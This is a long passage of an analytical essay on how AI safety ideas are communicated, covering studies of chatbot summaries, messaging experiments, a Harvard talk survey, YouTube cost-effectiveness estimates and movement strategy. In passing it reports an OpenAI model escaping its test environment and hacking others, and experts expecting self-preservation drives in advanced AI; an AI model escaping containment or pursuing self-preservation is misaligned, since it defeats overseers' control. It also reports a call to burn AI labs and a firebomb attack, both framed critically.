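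The task also affects how faithfully a chatbot describes a paper. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports no distortions in 75 answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to specific questions about papers on microbes and cancer, though the models left out some details that the human experts had included. A user who asks a chatbot how many people took part in a study may therefore get a more faithful answer than one who asks for an exciting summary.

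Some of the certainty in AI summaries comes from the scientists' own writing. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) reports that language models carried authors' favourable spin from medical abstracts into plain-language versions, even though the same models could detect the spin when asked. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that one model usually read a paper's main result as stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. Authors tend to put their doubts in the discussion, which chatbots often can't read because of a paywall.

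Readers can read more certainty into a claim even when its wording hasn't changed. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people statements such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which don't specify how many patients benefit. Laypeople took such statements to apply more widely than most scientists did, and found them more credible. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave higher ratings still. The public can therefore misread a sentence that a scientist's colleagues read correctly, much as the title of "AI 2027" misled people who never saw the forecasts behind it.

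### Effective altruism's public and inner messages

Deliberate omission is harder to establish. *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023), a University of Antwerp discussion paper, argues that from the beginning effective altruists talked to the public and new recruits about global poverty, while the movement's core was concerned with AI and other existential risks. Gleiberman writes that most of the public, the media and academia therefore misunderstand what the movement is for.

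This charge differs from one of exaggeration. A leaflet about malaria nets can be accurate in every sentence, with all the conditions intact, and still mislead a newcomer about what the movement's leaders care about most. The movement's own fidelity model doesn't cover this problem, because it deals with preserving an idea's nuance, not with which idea to mention first.

Defenders of the movement can reply that the ambiguity comes from its central idea. Someone who wants to do the most good with limited resources will favour poverty charities if they think nobody can reliably influence the distant future. Someone who thinks that people can influence it, and that it matters most, may favour AI safety. On this view, the ambiguity could arise without anyone hiding anything, because the movement is hard to describe briefly.

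The reply explains why one movement supports both causes, but not why introductions would feature one and internal discussions the other. Organisers may have started with poverty because it was easier to explain, or because they expected AI to put people off. Only the second reason makes the omission deliberate in the sense relevant here. Gleiberman's qualitative evidence can document such reasons when organisers wrote them down, but it can't show how many organisers shared them or how many recruits felt misled. She also describes the agenda as "hidden in plain sight", and people who looked could find it, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom published their arguments openly and major funders listed their grants for AI safety.

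Disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem, because newcomers rarely read the documents in which a movement explains its strategy. MIRI, for example, openly explained why its news service starts with everyday worries, but a reader who arrives through a story about privacy may never see that explanation.

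## Measured responses to warnings about AI

Comparing a paper with a film about it shows what the film-makers changed but not what viewers learned, so academics and campaigners have tested warnings about AI on audiences. Most asked how worried people were afterwards, and very few checked whether people could explain the danger.

### Extinction and present harms

Critics of AI safety often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024.

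Three groups of participants each read five headlines with the opening lines of their articles. One group read about existential risk, another about present harms and the third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That drop was just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of predictions they were testing,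 and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. People still thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation. But participants could rate both dangers highly, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose between them. The critics are also worried about legislators, editors and funders, whom the experiments did not test.

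### Wording, tone and subject

Critics also complain that popular accounts mislead people by describing AI in human terms. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 718 Americans articles about language models or about the systems that recommend films and products. About half read versions with human language, and the rest read neutral versions. For example, one article said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while its neutral version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

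The researchers compared 13 measures of opinion, including whether people might lose control of AI and whether it would replace doctors. The evidence favoured little or no effect of wording on 12 of them and was inconclusive on the other. Geoffrey Hinton's phrase "a self-preservation instinct" may therefore have less immediate effect on opinion than critics fear. But a reader could form a false idea of how AI works without changing any of these opinions.

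Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic danger. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, and the evidence for this change was overwhelming. They also had less confidence in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the questions themselves may explain some of the drop. The evidence was inconclusive on whether these readers became more worried about losing control of AI, the danger that most concerns AI safety advocates.

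Hou and colleagues gave their participants a comprehension test, but only to exclude careless readers. Of the 100 people assigned the alarming articles, 97 got at least seven of nine questions right. They had evidently understood the text, but a test given immediately after each article can't measure what they would remember later or whether they could spot a weak argument.

Tone can matter too. In a randomised experiment on 1,200 Americans, a fearful appeal about AI most increased estimates of the risk, while a hopeful one most increased support for regulation. The fearful appeal had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The best tone may therefore depend on the campaign's goal.

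Some campaigners think they should talk about something other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The lead researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the group of marketers that had already found extinction low on the public's list of worries. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

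Trippenbach and colleagues concluded that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. Their method can't establish that, because it only ranks messages against one another. One theme has to come last even if all 18 messages would move people to act. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could drag down its average, as a message about an AI therapist did for the mental health theme. The test also didn't require participants to act on the messages, for example by signing a petition.

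The ranking is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, since people can respond to a warning about extinction and respond more strongly to one about their jobs. But concern about jobs may not help a campaign against superintelligence. In the Seismic team's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely saw the threat as political. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends discussing current problems before future catastrophe. The firm ran focus groups in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. It found that a case for safety rules worked with all four groups if it began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, moved on to an OpenAI model that had escaped its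 test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups are small, so they can suggest a promising order but are poor evidence that the reverse order would fail.

None of these tests compared a theorist with a communicator. To do that, researchers could have an alignment researcher and a popular YouTuber deliver the same script to randomly chosen audiences, then ask people to explain the argument and say whether they believed it. The audiences would also need to include some machine-learning researchers, because a messenger who appeals to the public may put specialists off.

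### Early surveys before and after a warning

By 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, was measuring the effect of its media work by surveying people before and after they saw an article or video about AI. It counted the share who changed their minds about whether AI was an existential risk. The group's founder put the average lasting "conversion rate" at 22% in a 2025 comment on *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, and estimated that the group had converted about 1.8 million people.

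The second figure is much less reliable than the first. It relies mostly on newspaper circulation, which the founder admitted might be somewhat high, and someone who buys a newspaper may never read the article, as the survey participants did. The tests are also old. Many people in 2023 were hearing about the danger for the first time, so a similar article might change fewer minds now.

Noah Wilson, who argues for more outreach of this kind, ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute explainer about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% were at least moderately more worried that AI might cause a catastrophe, and 56% were at least moderately more in favour of federal regulation. The study had no comparison group that read about something else, so it is unclear how many people reported more concern simply because a researcher had asked them twice.

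### The Harvard talk

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about MIRI's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveys given to the audience before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

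| Familiarity with the subject before the talk | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One more person had heard nothing about the subject before. The researchers offered ranges of probability, such as 40–60%, and calculated the averages from the midpoints. The experts' average fell because two of the ten lowered their estimates.

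The survey had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of Soares's arguments from the effect of spending an hour thinking about extinction. Some people may also have given a higher answer because they knew what the speaker wanted, although the survey was anonymous. If the talk had been oversubscribed, the organisers could have allocated seats by lottery and also surveyed the people who missed out. Asking everyone again a month later would have shown whether the change lasted.

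The audience was also unusual. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and their median estimate before the talk was about 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people Soares had failed to persuade were more likely to leave early, the true rise was smaller than 6 points.

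Soares, the president of MIRI, was the speaker and co-wrote the book and the study. Kestin was the moderator. Both had reason to want the event to look successful, though they published the experts' result and a long list of limitations.

The experts' result is suggestive, but it rests on ten people who classified themselves as experts. None of the ten moved up. There would have been about an 8% chance of this if each had been as likely to move up as the people who knew "a great deal" (22%), so the survey can't show that experts differ from other well-informed people. The chance would have been about one in 10,000 if each had been as likely to move up as the newcomers (60%), so the gap between newcomers and experts is unlikely to be due to chance.

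Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to weigh the counterarguments, such as the idea that models trained on human writing might understand human values. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before, in which case the talk gave them nothing new to react to. Respondents reported their familiarity only after the talk, so the pattern may also arise partly because people whom Soares had shaken decided that they had known very little beforehand.

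Ten people in one hall can't represent specialists in general either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) asked AI experts to name the main misconception about catastrophic risk. One answered that people rule out such risk as impossible, and another said that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

The audience's confidence in its estimates also rose, by 0.3 points on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among people with little prior familiarity. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be something like the easiness effect, in which a clear account makes newcomers surer of their own judgement than they should be. A few questions about the argument itself could have helped to distinguish the two, but the survey had none.

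### Putting a price on attention

Donors who pay for AI safety videos want to know which ones are worth the money. In September 2025 Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch proposed a measure in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* Chen works at Manifund, a funding platform that had already backed such videos. A video's score is the product of six numbers:

views × length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

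They then divide the score by the cost of the video, including the value of any unpaid time. The first three numbers give the total minutes people spent watching, and the other three are judgements.

Audience quality is 1 for a random person in the world, and higher for people who are influential or might work on AI safety. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with an average minute of Robert Miles's videos, which score 1. It covers how well the message comes across and how important it is, so it does not measure how much of an original claim the video preserves. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear.

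Suppose a 10-minute video gets a million views, viewers watch 33% of it on average, and its fidelity is 0.2. With the other two weights at 1, it scores

1,000,000 × 10 × 0.33 × 0.2 = 660,000.

A 20-minute video with 100,000 views, the same share watched and a fidelity of 1 also scores 660,000. If the evaluator gives the second audience a weight of 4, that video scores 2,640,000 and ranks far ahead, entirely because of the weight.

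Abramovitch weighted Miles's audience at 12 and that of Rational Animations, the channel that adapts Yudkowsky's essays, at 4. He had asked about 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and all of them mentioned Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. But Abramovitch had found about 46 of the 50 at a San Francisco venue called Mox and a regular social event, and he accepted that this biased the sample towards people close to AI safety. The sample was unlikely to include people who watched Miles's videos and went into other work.

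A donor who wants people to fear AI would give a low or even negative alignment weight to a video that accurately reported a reassuring result. Such videos can make a communicator more believable, but on this measure they would score as poor value for money or even as harmful.

Abramovitch and Chen estimated that good channels deliver 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. They calculated that paying people the average world wage to watch videos would buy only 10 minutes per dollar, and that YouTube advertisements would buy about 8. These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage, because the 10 and the 8 are unadjusted minutes, while every channel's figure includes an audience weight of at least 2.

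### The creators' corrections

The video makers soon found mistakes. In the comments on the post, Michaël Trazzi, who makes interviews and short clips about AI, pointed out that the estimated viewing time for his TikTok clips was about ten times too low. He calculated that they should score 389 minutes per dollar instead of 18. Abramovitch replied that Trazzi had left out weeks of unpaid work. Trazzi recalculated with the higher cost and got 160 plain minutes per dollar.

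They also disagreed about the clips' quality. Abramovitch had given them an overall weight of 0.1. Trazzi first proposed 2, then lowered it to 1 after the AI researcher Neel Nanda doubted that anything on TikTok could have such high fidelity. The 160 minutes therefore count as 16 minutes under Abramovitch's weight and 160 under Trazzi's.

Miles reported in the same discussion that the estimate had overstated his funding by a factor of 3.3. It had also left out his videos for Computerphile, which account for most of the time people have spent watching him. He thought his cost-effectiveness was 12.5 to 14.8 times the post's figure. Chen explained that the original $1 million was meant to include the value of Miles's time, so part of that gap again came from a disagreement about unpaid work. Miles had not kept careful track of his grants and got his own total, about $300,000, from an AI research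 tool.

Errors this large could reorder almost any ranking. To their credit, Abramovitch and Chen had published their figures and asked for corrections, which let the creators find the mistakes. They also warned that the post should not cause large shifts in funding.

Mox was less cautious when it advertised a fellowship for 20 video creators. It called the opportunity "attention arbitrage" and said each dollar yields about 120 viewer minutes. Abramovitch had pointed out that his figures were averages over past spending, and that donors would probably need to know what the next dollar would achieve. The first dollars may have gone to unusually talented people, so 20 new creators could do much worse.

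### Watching, acting and understanding

The measure counts 100 people each watching one minute the same as one person watching 100 minutes. Several commenters objected that the first minute probably matters much more than the hundredth. One re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, using the original figures. Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217, followed by 80,000 Hours' channel AI in Context with 36, while Miles got 7 and Rational Animations 5.

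Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone takes action because of a video shorter than a minute. He may be right, but if so, donors should count the actions. Another commenter compared viewer minutes to the number of bed nets a charity hands out, which matters only if fewer people catch malaria. Lucia, who also commented, wanted evaluators to track changes in knowledge and behaviour as well as what people had watched.

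Counting actions instead of views can change how channels rank. A small channel called Siliconversations made a video urging people to email their political representatives, and about 80,000 views led to some 2,000 emails, or one for every 40 views. Trazzi had heard from ControlAI, whose email tool viewers used, that its collaboration with the much larger channel Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. Emails are better evidence of influence than views, but they don't show understanding, because someone can send one without being able to explain the danger.

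Martin Percy, a director of interactive videos, argued that YouTube gives creators no data on what viewers learn. He described workshops in which he asks people at the start and end how important AI is. The share comparing it to the evolution of humans typically rises from about 10% to 40%. Like the Harvard survey, this is limited to measuring a change of opinion.

Percy's other example tested learning more directly. People who learned resuscitation from an interactive video did 29% better six months later than people who learned it face to face. Percy acknowledged that he made both products. There is also a correct way to do chest compressions, but no equivalent correct answer for an argument about superintelligence. An AI safety channel could still ask viewers, some months after they watched, to state the argument and its main conditions.

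### What the AI in Context team learned

80,000 Hours started AI in Context in 2025, and by the end of that year its team had reviewed the first two long videos, one telling the story of "AI 2027" and the other about Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, calling itself "MechaHitler". The team had expected the "AI 2027" video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views.

| | "AI 2027" | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|
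| Cost, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Views by December 2025 | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |

AI in Context later reported that the two videos had passed 10 million and 3 million views. According to the December figures, the first had drawn about 525 minutes of viewing per dollar and the second about 144. The same people made both on similar budgets, so even a channel's own record does not reliably predict how its next video will do. The team had warned donors to expect such a drop after an exceptional first success.

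The team credited the results to the choice of topic, a strong opening, cinematic production and a charming presenter, Aric Floyd, who understood the subject well. It also tested different titles and thumbnails on YouTube after release, which it considered crucial. These explanations are plausible, but two successful videos are too few to show which factors mattered. Hank Green, the SciShow presenter, twice urged his followers to watch the second video. The team noticed no clear effect on views, though many people said they had subscribed because of him.

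Writing was the slowest part of the work. A script took three or four weeks, and the team was often still changing it during editing. The team looked for stories it could attach technical points to, and asked technical advisers to check the videos. A late correction to the script may therefore force the team to film again, which is expensive when a crew and studio cost tens of thousands of dollars.

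One critic complained that the first video told a story without making an argument. Another thought viewers would not learn how heavily the forecast depended on its authors' judgement. The team came to feel that it had not been stating its central message directly, and later made a video that went through the whole argument.

The team also thought an hour of viewing might be worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. The first video cost 11 cents per hour watched, so the equivalent of an hour's reading cost between 33 cents and $33. The team considered even the high figure reasonable compared with other 80,000 Hours programmes. But it had no good data on who was watching or whether they changed their behaviour, and it had not yet decided what it wanted viewers to do.

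## What researchers and campaigners say about dividing the work

A researcher considering joining these video makers may wonder how colleagues will react, since many scientists suspect that people who are good at explaining science to the public must be bad at doing it. This suspicion is called the Sagan effect, after the astronomer Carl Sagan, its best-known target.

### Carl Sagan and the National Academy of Sciences

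Carl Sagan established his scientific reputation with a model of how a greenhouse effect could make Venus as hot as it is. His 1980 television series *Cosmos* reached more than 400 million people. In 1992 the members of the US National Academy of Sciences, who elect the scientists they think most distinguished, rejected his candidacy.

Diamond (1997) writes in *Kinship With The Stars* that Sagan was among the top 60 candidates in a postal ballot. The annual meeting usually accepts all 60 without discussion, but this time the members held a special vote on Sagan alone. He needed two-thirds of the votes and got fewer than half, according to Caplan (2025) in *How stupid has science been?* Members are supposed to keep elections secret, but some were so angry that they told the press. Diamond, a member himself, missed the meeting and relied on those press reports.

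The reasons for the opposition to Sagan are known only at second hand. The physicist and novelist Benford reports in *Popular & Pilloried* that the astronomers backed Sagan and that the opposition came mainly from other fields, notably particle physics. Sagan's opponents disliked his public persona, called him arrogant and said his science was not good enough. Benford thought envy played some part.

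Sagan's biographers blame his fame, citing mainly how much he published. One of them, Michael Shermer, calculated that Sagan averaged a scientific paper a month, which would come to about 470 over his career. Morrison (2014) gives the total as more than 300 in *Carl Sagan*, the Academy's own memoir. Both figures are high, but neither shows whether the work was good enough. Morrison, who had been Sagan's student, describes him as an "idea person" who usually left the details to others.

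There are other explanations. Morrison writes that the dispute over nuclear winter made Sagan many enemies. Sagan's biographers attribute Harvard's refusal to give him tenure in the 1960s to the same prejudice, but he had not yet written his first major popular book or become a regular on television. He was already giving popular lectures at Harvard, though many astronomers there also disliked his outgoing manner and his interest in subjects outside traditional astronomy.

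Sagan lost an honour when the Academy rejected him, but he kept his professorship at Cornell. Two years later the Academy gave him a medal for his popular work as well as his research. He once said at a meeting organised by the Academy that most of the harm other scientists had done him was not serious.

### Publicly active scientists in France

In *Scientists who engage with society perform better academically*, Jensen, Rouquier and colleagues (2008) studied 3,659 researchers at the CNRS, France's large public research organisation. They compared publication records with the public talks, press interviews, school visits and similar work that the researchers had listed in their annual reports for 2004 to 2006.

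The main measure was the Hirsch index divided by the length of the scientist's career. A scientist with 20 papers cited at least 20 times each has a Hirsch index of 20. In the life sciences, researchers who did any public work scored 0.81 and the rest scored 0.75. The gap was similar in physics and slightly larger in earth sciences and astronomy, but in chemistry and engineering it was small enough to be due to chance. Scientists who had worked with the press scored 0.82, compared with 0.70 for those who had not. Scientists who had helped at open days scored slightly lower than those who had not, though that difference could also be due to chance.

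These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only failed scientists talk to the public, but they don't show that public work is harmless. Suppose journalists interview only scientists who would otherwise publish four papers a year, and the interviews reduce each scientist's output by half a paper. If their colleagues publish two papers a year, the interviewees still look more productive with 3.5, even though publicity has slowed them down.

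Jensen and colleagues think journalists' preference for eminent scientists is part of the explanation. Senior researchers also have teams that keep working while they are away, and some people are energetic at everything. Explaining research to outsiders may also improve the research. Seniority seems to matter a good deal, since among researchers of the same rank, age and discipline, the Hirsch index did not predict who did public work.

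The study also followed 586 candidates for promotion to senior posts, of whom 179 succeeded. Among candidates of similar age and publication record, those who did public work had about 1.5 times the odds of promotion. That would raise a 30% chance to 39%, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Jensen and colleagues describe the effect on careers as almost nil. The effect was clearly positive only in the life sciences. In earth sciences and astronomy, Sagan's area, the estimate was negative, though this too could be due to chance.

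A single event in three years counted as public work, and only about 4% of CNRS researchers did ten or more. The findings therefore mostly concern people who give an occasional talk, not celebrities. They also leave out any young scientist who never got a CNRS job because a hiring committee disliked their popular writing.

Scientists' own accounts are gloomier than the French figures. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2006 Royal Society survey in which 20% of scientists said that colleagues think less of people who do public work. In *How Academic Biologists and Physicists View Science Outreach* (2012), interviewees thought such work brought them little benefit, especially when seeking tenure. Martinez-Conde and Macknik, in *Scientists Should Speak Out More*, conclude from the few studies available that the Sagan effect is still a problem. They quote the primatologist Frans de Waal, who said he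 usually learned of colleagues' complaints about his popular work through friends.

Both pictures may be accurate, since scientists can sneer at a colleague's television appearances and still vote to promote him. Researchers could test whether such attitudes affect hiring by sending committees applications that are identical except that some mention a successful video channel. To be useful to AI safety, the experiment would also need a version in which the applicant uses the channel to demand a ban on superintelligence, because telling colleagues to stop their research is much riskier than explaining one's own at a school.

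### What AI experts know about AI safety

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, about the AI safety movement's ideas. Seventy-eight percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival.

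The paper's abstract wrongly reports that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. The detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well, 37% knew at least a little about it, and others had heard only the name. The abstract therefore exaggerates the academic's warning that experts misunderstand AI safety.

Just over half of the experts agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, so many must have accepted something close to the thesis without knowing its name. The survey also found that 41% had little or no knowledge of Markov random fields, a technical tool from their own subject.

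The 78% is also weak evidence of how concerned experts are. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. Field got replies from only about one in ten of the people emailed, and those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The survey was done before the escapes and break-ins of 2026.

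Field suspects that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the research. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI read about it.

In a small experiment within the survey, Field randomly gave each expert one of four passages to read. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell and one from *Situational Awareness*, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One expert complained that a passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

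A short reading therefore did little to change experts' minds, although with 87 people spread over four passages, the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A longer explanation might still work. Machine-learning researchers who don't work on safety are hard to reach for a movement that divides its work, because theorists write papers that assume safety vocabulary and communicators make videos for people who have never trained a model.

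### The movement's mistakes, as insiders saw them in 2023

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked each expert what big mistakes the movement had made.

| Mistake | Experts who named it |
|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract theoretical arguments | 9 |
| Being too insular | 8 |
| Communicating badly with the wider world | 6 |
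| Helping to bring the leading AI companies into existence | 5 |
| Deferring to a few leading thinkers | 4 |
| Calling for a pause | 3 |
| Neglecting the public and government | 3 |

These numbers are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available to answer, which is an important gap in the sample.

The experts' most common complaint was about the theory itself rather than popular accounts of it. They had in mind Yudkowsky's Sequences and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had also introduced many people to the subject. If the original argument is weak, a faithful popular account spreads that weakness. Evan Hubinger, one of the 17 experts, defended the early theorists, saying that theory was the best anyone could do when there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on.

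The experts disagreed about tone. Four thought some advocates came across as too extreme or weird. The AI researcher David Krueger thought the movement was too afraid of clear, attention-getting sentences like "AI might take over". Two experts complained about jargon such as "x-risk" and "p(doom)".

Holly Elmore, who runs the American branch of the protest group PauseAI, thought AI safety researchers neglected the public because they enjoyed technical work and so wanted the solution to be technical. She may be right about some of them, but the same bias could lead campaigners to favor campaigns. Richard Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, worried that the movement's pursuit of money and private influence made outsiders distrust its motives.

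This was the situation in early 2024. MIRI has since adopted its policy of candour, and donors have spent more on videos than the three experts who complained of neglect would have expected. The debate is now about what kind of public effort the movement should make.

### Against building a movement

Researchers and campaigners take three positions on how to divide the work. They mostly recommend the kind of work they already do, and none of them has tested a strategy against the alternatives.

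In September 2025, two weeks before MIRI's book came out, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argued in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular campaign would damage AI safety's two best assets, its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's unprompted support.

Leicht's best argument is that protest sways politicians more when it looks genuine. In 2025, 99 US senators voted to drop a proposal that would have stopped states from regulating AI, and he thinks they did so because the opposition looked genuine. A few thousand angry callers can't decide an election, but a senator takes them as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. She has less reason to believe that if donors recruited the callers.

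Suppose the senator at first thinks it equally likely that her voters care about AI and that they don't. If she gets many calls 80% of the time when voters care and 10% of the time when they don't, getting many calls should raise her estimate of the chance that they care to 89%. If a well-funded campaign can produce that many calls 60% of the time even when voters don't care, the same calls should raise her estimate only to 57%. People who would have called anyway also lose influence, because she can't tell them from the callers the campaign recruited.

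Leicht also thinks AI safety is a poor subject for a mass movement. Supporters rally around a simple demand and feel betrayed when it changes, but useful AI policy changes constantly. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. Supporters also cannot see whether a policy has reduced the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths. He expects such a movement to drift towards causes that are easier to campaign on. He accepts that radicals can help moderates through the radical flank effect, but only if people can tell the two apart, which is difficult when the same donors fund both.

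But the senator has other ways to find out what voters think, such as independent polls, which don't depend on who organised the callers. Opponents such as David Sacks, who has talked of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", already accuse the movement of buying support, so avoiding mass campaigns may not protect anyone from the charge. And working quietly with people in power has produced fragile results. Transformer points to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor cancelled, and to the European Union's AI Act, which the EU then moved to weaken and delay.

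Leicht's argument would look weaker if politicians still treated voters' fears as genuine when they knew who had paid for the campaign. There is a little evidence that they do. Senator Ted Cruz voiced alarm in September 2026, well after the movement's funding had become a public issue, but he was reacting to Jacob Coxon's resignation, not to a mass campaign. A clearer test would compare how legislators' offices respond to similar letters, only some of which disclose that a funded group organised them.

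### Giving up control of the message

In March 2026, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's San Francisco office drew at most a couple of hundred people, in a city with a long history of protest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that, at least for now, protests against superintelligence can attract only a limited number of people, and that advocates should ally with people who worry about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres.

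The strongest reason for AI safety advocates to ally with other groups is political power. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, says advocates can't match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with groups that already have power. One network of pro-AI political funds claims to have raised $140 million. Unions, parents and local residents can offer votes and, in some cases, strikes or boycotts. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* also tells advocates to go to unions, churches and town halls and talk to people as equals.

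John Sherman, a former television producer who now campaigns on AI risk, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Like Hayek's intellectuals, they would use their own words, so the movement would give up much of its control over what people say in its name. People may find a neighbour easier to trust than a researcher from California, but the neighbour is less likely to know the caveats to a claim.

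The allies could get what they want while the advocates don't. A law that protects children from chatbots, for example, does nothing to stop a company from building superintelligence. Minh Nguyen, a climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that passionate people who understand the subject badly would overwhelm such an alliance, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. McCoy replies that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that the groups that organise will shape the result. That is a good reason to take part, but it doesn't show that the other groups will include extinction risk in their demands once the bargaining starts.

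Loose control of the message can also hurt the experts. The Center for AI Safety, the research nonprofit behind the 2023 statement on extinction, hired Sherman as its director of public engagement. It parted with him little more than two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

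The worry became more serious in April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly written about extinction risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests that a large movement would give angry people something better to do, and notes that decades of climate activism have not produced the violence one might expect. That suggestion may be right, but one attack is too little evidence to tell whether a larger movement would prevent such violence or encourage it.

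Leicht and the coalition's supporters disagree less than they appear to. He favours small groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation about child sexual abuse material. He would also welcome groups for workers or artists. But he wants them to stay separate and not look like branches of AI safety, while McCoy and Sherman want to join them together.

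If legislatures pass several of such a coalition's bills on children, jobs and data centres, but none of them restrains the development of the most advanced AI, the coalition will have had political success without achieving what AI safety advocates joined it to do. It would also be a bad sign if people who joined because they were worried about their jobs were no more concerned about losing control of AI a year later.

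### From agreement to urgency

In *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (80,000 Hours, 25 November 2026), Rob Wiblin says he thinks most of the persuading is done. He says large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast but chooses between candidates based on food prices gives neither of them a reason to act on AI. Wiblin argues that the American government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if that were its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and the necessary machines come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. He therefore asks worried readers to become communicators themselves by telling friends and family about their fears, posting their opinions online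 and contacting their representatives.

The agreement may be shallower than Wiblin suggests. Most Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast, but people can think so because they worry about jobs or schools. If they come to care more about AI, they may push politicians towards rules on those things. Wiblin also calls opinion on AI "very flexible", so it could move back.

Wiblin's methods are better suited to spreading concern than understanding. Repeated social media posts can show politicians how many people are worried, and Wiblin wants them partly to counter automated accounts that oppose regulation. But the posts don't explain why anyone should worry, and friends who have all watched the same video are not independent sources. He also suggests sending people long interviews and explanatory videos, which could convey some of the reasoning behind the concern.

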